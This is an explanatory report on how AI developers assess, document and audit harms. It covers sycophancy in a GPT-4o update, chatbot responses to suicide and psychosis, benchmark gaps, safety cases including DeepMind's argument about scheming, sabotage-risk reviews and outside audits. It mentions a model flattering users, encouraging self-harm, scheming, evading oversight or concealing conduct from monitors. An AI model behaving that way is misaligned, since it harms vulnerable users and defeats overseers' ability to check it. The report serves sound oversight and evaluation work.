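OpenAI considered persuasion before dropping it, but some harms are never considered because nobody is looking for them. These *low-salience harms* get little attention whatever their size. They are a different problem from improbable harms, which may take millions of trials to rule out. A low-salience harm that occurs in one conversation in 100 would probably show up within a few hundred, but only if somebody looks for it. A developer could run millions of tests for weapons advice without learning whether its model flatters people.

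### The sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI ran before the launch. Automated tests covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Staff tried the model, as did a small number of users in a trial. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test measured it.

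Some expert testers were concerned about the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these warnings against good test scores and a positive response from trial users, and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was weak evidence on this point because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. Users' approval therefore shaped both the training and the final check, so the check was likely to miss an overly agreeable model.

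The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to let problems such as deception or invented facts block a launch even if the only evidence is testers' judgement. The second promise is more valuable because testers may notice the next problem that no test covers.

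### Psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance

OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance on ChatGPT in April 2025, but had not made it part of launch testing. When GPT-5 came out in August, the company was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models.

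In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of users who showed signs of three problems in a given week, but not the number of users. The numbers in the table are those shares multiplied by 850 million, the approximate number of weekly users that *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses for December 2025. The last two columns show how often GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in new tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

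| Possible sign of | Share of weekly users | People implied | GPT-5 before the update | GPT-5 after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 595,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,275,000 | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1,275,000 | 50% | 97% |

Some people belong to more than one group, so the rows can't be added together. The estimates are uncertain because software that looks for rare signs of distress flags some people wrongly and misses others. The estimates also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many of these users would have been in distress anyway.

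OpenAI already had standard tests for suicide and self-harm, and the earlier GPT-5 did best there. It did much worse on psychosis and emotional reliance, which OpenAI added to its standard tests only in October. The three tests may not be equally hard, but the pattern suggests that developers fix the problems they measure. The new model's gains were probably smaller in ordinary use than in these tests, because OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong and used the same definitions to train and grade the model. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable responses.

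In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US conversations in which people sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimated that conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, even though chatbots failed less often. The failure totals are probably too high, because the failure rates come from OpenAI's difficult tests, which the company says do not represent average traffic.

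In May 2026, OpenAI described work to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. The work focused on self-harm and harm to others, and the company named biology and cybersecurity as possible next areas. Emotional reliance, the closest of the three problems to sycophancy, also develops gradually, but the work did not focus on it.

### Why some harms get less attention

Some harms are overlooked partly because others are easier to picture. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) cite research showing that memorable incidents have too much influence on how people judge risk. They add that development teams have an incentive to call risks manageable, because a higher rating may delay a launch.

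Some harms are also easier to measure. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 developer reports from 0 to 3 on how much detail they gave about seven kinds of social impact. For the 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025, the average was 1.36 for sensitive content (such as hate speech), 0.18 for environmental impact, and zero for the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. One developer told the researchers that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than the other impacts.

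Developers used to report environmental impacts in much more detail, so difficulty can't be the only reason they now report less. The average was 2.25 for four models released in the third quarter of 2022. Another interviewee said companies had stopped reporting because the environment had become "a touchy subject". The researchers interviewed only ten people, and developers may run tests they don't publish.

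A third interviewee said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us". If so, any list in a law or code has a lot of influence, including on outside researchers. For example, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) combines 19 public benchmarks under the EU code's four mandatory risks. This is a sensible way to check compliance, but the dashboard has no heading for discrimination or public mental health.

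The people who negotiate a list have a lot of power over which harms get onto it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reports considerable tension over whether the EU code should concentrate on extreme risks or give equal weight to others, such as risks to fundamental rights. The code's list of four mandatory risks barely mentions fundamental rights. In a March 2025 joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups objected to a draft that listed other risks only for "potential consideration".

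Amodio similarly argues in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* that when industry leads the committees that write technical standards, it influences which harms are treated as needing regulation. This is plausible, since the European standards bodies felt they lacked the expertise to set limits on discrimination. But companies know the technology best, so it would be better to add (and pay) members who understand the overlooked harms than to remove the engineers.

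### What current tests miss

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 170 tested only for known risks, mostly with predetermined prompts, and just two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. Only 72 stated which risks they left out.

Severe dangers can be overlooked too. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared about 195,000 questions from six benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU code. On average, 61.6 per cent of the relevant questions in a benchmark concerned invented facts, and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. None concerned a model evading human oversight, copying itself or developing AI on its own. Developers have other tests for some of these abilities, so the result mainly shows the limits of popular public benchmarks.

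The number of tests for a risk can also mislead. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found nine benchmarks that focus on the risks of several agents working together. All nine put the agents in a closed environment with limited tools, so they may miss problems that arise when agents have more freedom.

Some harms depend less on the model than on how people use it. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children by their main cause. They attributed only 15 per cent to the model's technical behaviour and 59 per cent to how organisations designed, deployed or governed the product. In one case, a school's weapon detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A better detector would make fewer such mistakes, but the school could also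 have had a person check the image before armed police responded. (The percentages are rough, because the researchers agreed only moderately about causes.)

### The EU code's further risks

The EU code does mention many of the neglected harms. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* requires developers to draw on these examples when they look for risks beyond the mandatory four:

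- major accidents and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure
- public mental health
- freedom of expression, non-discrimination and privacy
- the environment and non-human welfare
- economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power
- illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent

Developers still decide which of these risks are systemic and so need full tests. They could count OpenAI's two cases as systemic, because public mental health is on the list and the code gives weight to risks that grow with the number of users. But the code also requires a systemic risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, which could exclude sycophancy, just as it could exclude bias in hiring.

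METR's (2025) example of a company framework lists non-human welfare among the risks that the company reviews. A review need not include a test, but at least one test exists. AnimalHarmBench, published in 2025, measures the risk that a model's answers will contribute to harming animals. Animals can't complain, so user reports will reveal little, and testing matters more than usual. People disagree about how much animals' interests should count, which makes it hard to set a pass mark, but a developer could publish its results without one.

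### Five ways to find gaps

| Method | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a fixed set of questions | Unexpected behaviour | Effects that take months |
| Incident databases | Sudden, newsworthy harm | Private or gradual harm |
| Harm taxonomies (organised lists of possible harms) | Known harms that have no test | Harms that nobody has named |
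| Consulting affected groups | Problems that developers don't experience | Harms that people don't notice |
| A reserved budget for unlisted harms | Problems that somebody already suspects | Problems that nobody suspects |

The EU code requires open-ended testing, but only to understand risks that the developer has already identified. To find new ones, testers also need time to explore without a particular risk in mind.

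Incident databases are good evidence that a harm is real, but a low count in one is poor evidence that the harm is rare. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) reports that the MIT AI Incident Tracker held 1,498 incidents in June 2026, with 567 classed under malicious actors, 42 under human-computer interaction and 24 under socioeconomic and environmental harms. In another database, Mengesha and colleagues found only two incidents for 2024 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm. They estimated that there were 2.4 million such conversations that year. Even if that estimate is 1,000 times too high, the database recorded fewer than one case in 1,000.

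A taxonomy can help reveal overlooked harms. The one Jiao and colleagues used includes desensitisation, but none of their 1,331 incidents fell into that category. Either the harm is rare or nobody reports it, and a small study could show which.

Consultation can supply knowledge that engineers lack. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its October 2025 update, though they agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a response was desirable. Clinicians also can't fully represent patients. The EU code suggests interviews, surveys and community consultations that include vulnerable groups.

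A reserved budget lets staff act on what the other methods find. Suppose a developer spends $2 million a year on testing and sets aside 5 per cent, or $100,000, for harms not on its list. A tester who thinks an update seems "slightly off" could give the old and new versions the same 500 conversations in which a user proposes a bad idea. If the old version endorses 10 per cent of the ideas and the new one 20 per cent, the difference is much too large to be chance. One person could mark all 1,000 answers in about a week.

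### Keeping the list manageable

A strong objection to testing every release for every listed harm is that the list would never stop growing. Every group can name another harm, and nobody wants to be responsible for removing one. If each test cost $5,000, testing for 1,000 risks would cost $5 million per release, and staff might run many shallow tests instead of a few good ones.

Developers can instead test for the most severe dangers at every release and rotate through the rest. Suppose 200 lesser harms have usable tests, and a developer can run only 20 of them per release. With a fixed rotation, it would test for each harm once every ten releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so at that pace a full cycle would take about two years. The developer would also know which tests were coming and could prepare for them.

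Choosing 20 at random each time solves the second problem, but each harm would have a 35 per cent chance of going untested for ten releases in a row (0.9 to the power 10). A better method is to have an outsider shuffle the 200 harms, keep the order secret and work through them 20 at a time. This tests every harm within ten releases, and the developer can't easily predict which will come next.

Random selection also helps show how much the permanent list leaves out. If 4 of the 20 tests reveal a serious problem, about 40 of the 200 harms probably need attention, though the true number could easily be half that or nearly double. The developer can move the harms whose tests revealed problems to the permanent list, and return them to the rotation after several tests find none.

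## How can the judgement calls be made open to checking?

Somebody has to decide which harms go on the permanent list and which ones to leave to monitoring. Suppose a developer writes, "We judged the risk of manipulation to be low and will monitor it." That sentence hides at least four judgements:

- which harms count (a shift in users' political opinions, or only fraud?)
- how likely they are ("low" could mean one in ten or one in a million)
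- how much risk is acceptable
- when the developer had done enough testing to stop

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) call the choice of an acceptable level of risk an important political question, which governments have mostly left to AI companies. The companies have an interest in the answer. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) warned that a developer could argue for raising the death toll that defines a catastrophe so that its model falls into a lower risk class. A committee of Britain's House of Commons put defining harms and acceptable risks first in the list of ten gaps in its report *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026).

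Writing these judgements down lets a reader find the one they dispute and work out how much depends on it, though it won't make people agree about them.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The writer spells out how the evidence supports the safety claim, and reviewers then look for "defeaters", doubts that would break the argument if true.

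The restaurant chain could write a small safety case for its assistant:

- **Claim:** no more than 50 customers a year will receive a wrong allergy answer and then be served the dish.
- **Evidence:** the assistant answered 1,000 test questions correctly, and in a trial kitchen staff caught nine out of ten unsafe orders.
- **Argument:** the test puts the error rate below 0.3 per cent, so 100,000 questions a year produce at most 300 wrong answers. Staff catch 90 per cent of those, which leaves 30.
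- **Defeater:** staff check only orders marked "allergy", and a customer who just asks whether the satay contains nuts doesn't get the mark.

If half of the 300 wrong answers reach customers unmarked, the total rises from 30 to 165 and the claim fails. A reader who saw only the two test results would have no reason to ask about the mark.

Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method's substance. Most AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers test their engines too, but their safety cases also rest on decisions they made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety case when development begins and revise it until they retire the system. This suits monitored risks well, because new evidence about them keeps arriving.

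Google DeepMind published a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It argued that a model with bad goals could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of this safety case by six people, who worked on it for about a day a week over three months. The reviewers could not tell what counted as "severe harm", or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

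The reviewers also challenged the premise about stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with no stealth involved. This accident doesn't show that a scheming model would succeed, but it weakens the assumption that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. The reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini did badly on those tasks, and only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use. They could find these problems because Google DeepMind had set out its argument unusually clearly.

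### Estimating the harm that AI adds

A safety case can reach its conclusion without ever estimating how much harm to expect. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, offer a way to make that estimate. They divide cybercrime into ten pathways, such as phishing and ransomware, and calculate for each:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

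They do this with and without AI, and add up the difference across all the pathways to get the harm that AI adds. They then multiply that harm by an exposure factor for each way of releasing the model, which is 1 for ordinary public access.

For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, a 50 per cent success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which comes to $100 billion a year. They assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would lead to 10 per cent more attempts, and that 60 per cent of the extra attempts would succeed. That adds 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. The 60 per cent comes from a test by UK AISI, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts.

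Over all ten pathways, the harm without AI is $500 billion a year, and the model adds $67.9 billion if anyone can use it.

| Release option | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

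Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as the comparison point, a figure taken from the state laws' definition of a catastrophe. They warn that the laws apply this figure to a single incident, while theirs is a total for the year.

They also acknowledge the other weaknesses. The exposure factors are their own guesses. They chose the figures for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion, a total that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They leave out the help that AI gives defenders. They also estimated the 60 per cent success rate a second way, by multiplying the chances of success at each step in an attack, and got 8.4 per cent. With that lower rate, the two pathways that depend on the success rate would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

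The estimate could also be too low, because it counts only extra attacks. If existing ransomware gangs also used the model and their success rate rose from 50 to 60 per cent, that alone would add $20 billion.

Anterola and colleagues therefore firmly endorse only one result, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. That estimate seems fairly safe. Their assumed increases in attacks, between 2 and 20 per cent, are also guesses, but all of them would have to be about 68 times too high for the total to be only $1 billion.

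The framework also shows what to measure next. To get below $1 billion, a scheme for vetted customers would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the public level. An auditor could check this by measuring, for example, how many impostors get through the identity checks. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to give any figure, and said what was missing.

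### Asking experts for ranges

Where data are missing, developers have to rely on expert judgement, which they can collect using established methods. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. In the IDEA method (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate, discusses the differences with the others, and estimates again.

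Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used a less careful method. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer to the crucial question was "<50% chance", so all 16 could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 per cent. Five people initially gave other answers, and the company contacted them to clarify. It also told staff in the survey's introduction that the survey would help to rule the danger in or out. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either an option such as "<1%" or a blank space for any percentage.

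The choice between testing and monitoring can also depend on how the experts' answers are combined. Suppose five experts put the chance of the pathogen danger at one in 500, 2,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 100,000. The median is one in 10,000, and the average is about one in 1,900. Under the test-or-monitor formula, testing was worthwhile if the chance was above about one in 4,700, so the developer would test if it used the average but only monitor if it used the median. If the experts are equally credible, the average is better for calculating expected loss because it gives proper weight to the chance that the most worried expert is right. Whichever method the developer uses, it should choose it before seeing the answers and keep the individual estimates on file.

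### Checklists for reporting tests

Most developers could adopt a reporting checklist straight away, such as the one Yu and colleagues drew up from their review of safety benchmarks. Testers using it list the risks they left out, state their assumptions (for example, that users write single messages in English), and acknowledge that a pass provides no evidence about untested dangers.

It also asks them to call a test result an "observed rate" and to keep the word "probability" for estimates that take account of real use. The two can be very different. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of prompts about self-harm and 15.2 per cent of prompts for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But self-harm came up in only 0.05 per cent of real queries, and sexual content in 5.93 per cent. Multiplying each failure rate by its frequency gives about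 one failure in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. (This assumes that real requests are as hard to handle as the benchmark's, and it ignores how much harm each failure does.)

Publishing the inputs also lets readers catch mistakes. For violence and extremism, Yu and colleagues give a combined rate of 1.15 per cent, but their inputs multiply to about 0.15 per cent.

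### A sample record

A developer could combine these methods in a one-page record for each risk it leaves to monitoring. In this example, the published experiment is the eight-week study of covert persuasion, and everything else is invented.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Risk | The chatbot gradually shifts users' political opinions without their noticing |
| Scope | Version 7, text conversations in English. Nobody has assessed voice or other languages. |
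| Decision | Release without a test and monitor |
| Reason | Measuring a one-point shift would take about 38,000 people and eight weeks. Staff can withdraw a bad version in a day, but can't undo changes of opinion. |
| Evidence | A published experiment found a one-point shift on one policy after eight weeks. In a sample of 10,000 political conversations, version 6 argued for one side unprompted in 10 (observed rate 0.1%, 95% range 0.05% to 0.18%). |
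| Expert estimate | Chance that version 7 shifts opinion by more than three points in a year: average 5%, individual answers from 1% to 15% |
| Not known | Effects on other topics or after more than eight weeks |
| Decided by | Head of safety, 11 January 2027 |
| Disagreed | A policy researcher wanted a test first, because a one-point shift among 50 million users could change 500,000 minds |
| Trigger for a test | 20 or more unprompted arguments in a monthly sample of 10,000 political conversations, or a new study that finds a shift of more than three points |
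| Action | Start an eight-week experiment within 30 days and restore version 6 in the meantime |
| Review date | 12 July 2027, or before the release of version 8 if that is sooner |

An assessor can use the entry for disagreement to decide where to look first. Here the two sides accept the same evidence but disagree about whether a one-point shift is acceptable, so more data might not settle the matter.

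### Choosing the trigger

A vague trigger, such as "if concerns arise", allows a developer to postpone the test indefinitely. One can calculate how often a numerical trigger will fail. If the chatbot's true rate stays at 0.1 per cent, a trigger of 20 cases in a monthly sample will go off by chance about once in 24 years. If the rate triples, the trigger has a 98 per cent chance of going off each month, but if the rate only doubles, the chance is 53 per cent. Lowering the trigger to 15 cases would raise the chance of detecting a doubling to about 90 per cent, but would also cause roughly one false alarm a year, each leading to an expensive experiment.

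Counting cases won't help if the monitoring stops working or the original reasoning no longer applies. Barrett and colleagues say that a safety case should state what behaviour would invalidate it, especially since developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities that the case assumes a model lacks. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 listed the assumptions that had to hold for its conclusions to cover later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) suggested adding another: that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. If another developer started to, someone would have to reassess the risk even if no monitor had raised an alarm.

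Triggers based on tests need the same precision. Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should need stronger safeguards once its success rate on the full simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, with a limit of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed in advance. A single success is enough under their statistical rule, so the number of attempts matters a great deal. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

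### False precision and arguments written backwards

A figure like $67.9 billion looks like a measurement, and people may repeat it without the warnings. Some critics go further and argue that probabilities suit machines whose parts wear out but don't suit AI, because AI failures come from complicated interactions with people and institutions. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same problem. Engineers in those fields use rough estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk, then add safety margins.

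That argument supports making estimates but does little to justify reporting them to decimal places. It would be better to report the result for public access as "$14 billion to $136 billion", the range that follows from uncertainty about the baseline alone. Caputo and colleagues suggest using numbers where the field has good data, as in cybersecurity, and, where the error bars would be unacceptably large, describing scenarios instead. They doubt that anyone can usefully put a number on damage to fundamental rights.

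A developer may also decide to release a model first and write the argument afterwards. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers trying to demonstrate safety may unintentionally choose tests that are less likely to reveal a dangerous ability. The developer can make this harder by dating the record and setting the trigger and the stopping rule for tests before any results arrive. Outside reviewers can also analyse for themselves how a model could cause harm and try to show that it is unsafe, as Barrett and colleagues did. But their single round of review took about four person-months, longer than most developers would want to wait.

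### Keeping some of the record confidential

Publishing everything would sometimes be dangerous. A political operator would learn from the sample record how much covert persuasion the developer's monitor allows, and a similar record about cyberattacks could help criminals find the weakest safeguard. Developers also have legitimate trade secrets to protect.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer say publicly that confidential evidence exists, explain what part it plays in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Regulators can receive the full version, as the EU's AI Office already does with developers' reports. For the sample record, the developer could publish the reason, the disagreement and the review date, and give the exact trigger only to the regulator.

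Someone outside the company still needs to check that it redacts only what it should. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report and judged the five redactions by their scope, the reasons given, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with Anthropic. It found that disclosing any of the five passages would have somewhat harmed Anthropic's interests without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have published part of one. A weakness of the arrangement was that METR had agreed to let Anthropic veto publication of its later review of the report on automated research. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and METR wants future agreements to let companies redact reviews but not block them. A regulator with legal powers would not need the company's permission.

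### Do such records change decisions?

There is little evidence that safety cases improve safety. Older industries have used them for decades, but Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which people use the document merely to approve what they were going to do anyway. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. The falls in pollution and foodborne illness under rules that required companies to plan are more encouraging, but those rules did not require safety cases.

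In AI, reviews have so far improved companies' reports more clearly than their decisions. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the company's report alone. Months of public use without credible reports of such automation helped persuade METR. That is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but it could not have been available before release. METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the staff survey, but the conclusion stayed the same.

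Anthropic says drafting an earlier pilot report and working with its reviewers led it to "substantially revise" its ideas about how harm might happen. Anthropic (2025) described the pilot as "not currently load-bearing" under company policy, so it had no formal role in any decision. It is also unclear whether Google DeepMind used its safety case when it decided to deploy Gemini.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that downgraded the safety verdict it had given in February. Outsiders could see the change because Anthropic had put the earlier verdict in writing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards. In the same report, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a stronger model, "Model 2", outside the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees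 AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Nothing public shows whether preparing the report influenced that choice.

Two models announced in April 2026 give the clearest sign that a written trigger can matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed it as High under its written threshold, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack six times, but this triggered no procedure under Anthropic's main safety policy, which had dropped cyberattacks in February. Anthropic could still choose to restrict the model, but that policy did not require it to.

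Two models are too few to prove much. Regulators could cheaply collect better evidence by having each developer record its plans before a review and its actions afterwards, then counting how often the two differ.

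## Who checks compliance, and who pays?

A developer's written record is good evidence only if an outside assessor can compare it with what the company did. The assessor needs access to the models and documents, enough time, the right expertise and permission to publish. Without a legal requirement, the developer controls all of these except the expertise.

### What an assessor needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators can only send the model prompts and read its replies, as an ordinary customer can. They can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that the developer could remove at any time, and they learn nothing about versions that only staff use. Better access includes the model's written reasoning, versions without safeguards, internal test results and interviews with staff.

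Assessors also need time to use this access, and some now get only a few days. A full check requires knowledge of weapons, computer security, machine learning and company governance. Few organisations have all of this knowledge, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor bring in subcontractors.

The right to publish is the most disputed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditors, reproduces terms that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. Under these terms, evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could generally publish anything else, including concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) describes OpenAI's principles for assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication. A delay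 is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company skipped one of its own tests, because publishing that would not help attackers.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how far to trust an audit.

| Level | Typical length | What the assessor can conclude | What could still go unnoticed | Rough price |
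|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system shows no glaring problems | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | In the areas sampled, the company ran the tests it describes and followed its own rules | Problems elsewhere in the company, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
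| 3. High | Several years | No major training run is hidden, and most corner-cutting would come to light | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | The company is complying, even if it has tried hard to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues estimate these prices "with very high uncertainty". When they wrote in January 2026, only level 1 was achievable. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI developers generally, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

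The main weakness of level 1 is the abstraction error, where an audit is right about what it examined but misleading about the company. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot has good safeguards while staff use a more capable version that has none. The finding can also go out of date within days if the developer changes a filter or adds a tool.

Levels 1 and 2 can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they are much less likely to catch lies. A regulator that receives a clean level 2 report still has to assume that the company told the auditor the truth. That is probably acceptable for most purposes, but less so when a company could gain billions by releasing a model early.

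### METR's investigation of OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to an unusually well-documented outside investigation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

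METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits for using AI models. It estimates that it used about $400,000 worth, ten times the cost of the public agent leaderboard. Three people could not read so much material, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, adds that the investigation used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. If the two models had similar weaknesses, the analysis could have missed some of what the attackers did.

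The credits created a weaker conflict of interest than a fee would have, because METR could not use them to pay salaries. OpenAI had more influence in other ways. It set the dates the investigation covered, supplied the transcripts, and could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope, so METR could explain how the agents behaved but could not judge whether OpenAI had responded properly.

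OpenAI was also more open than it had to be. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice and gave them broader data after they pointed out gaps. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that it worried its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected "judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. It would have had the same worry if a charity had bought the credits, because OpenAI could still have refused it access next time. A legal right of access would therefore do more for METR's independence than a different source of funding.

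METR's other work fits this pattern. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The assessments it lists as having no company involvement include several of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights are published.

### Five ways to organise and fund checking

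| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Small developers and academic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hires an auditor | The developer | The developer | Small firms pay a larger share of their revenue |
| Levy on the industry | All developers, in proportion to revenue | A regulator | Small firms pay little, and universities could compete for the work |
| Public institute | Taxpayers | The government | Free, but the institute may have no time for minor models |
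| State-certified verifiers | Probably the developer that wants verification | Probably the developer, from an approved list | Depends on the cost of certification |
| Assessors inside the company | The company pays for computing, and the assessor may pay its own staff | The company | Impractical for a small firm, and hard for academics with other duties |

Large developers can easily afford to pay for their own audits. A $1 million audit costs 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, the threshold in the state laws. But even the cheapest level 1 audit would cost a start-up that earns $5 million 6 per cent of its annual revenue. Illinois avoids this problem by requiring audits only of large developers, though a small firm might still need one if its customers or insurers started to ask for it.

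The developer's freedom to choose its auditor is a bigger problem than the payment. Suppose five auditors each have an independent 30 per cent chance of passing a company that ought to fail. If the company can try them all and publish only the best result, it has an 83 per cent chance of a pass. If a regulator assigns one at random, the chance is 30 per cent, even though the company pays the same fee. Illinois bans payment that depends on the result, which helps, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at level 3, nobody should take money from the company under audit.

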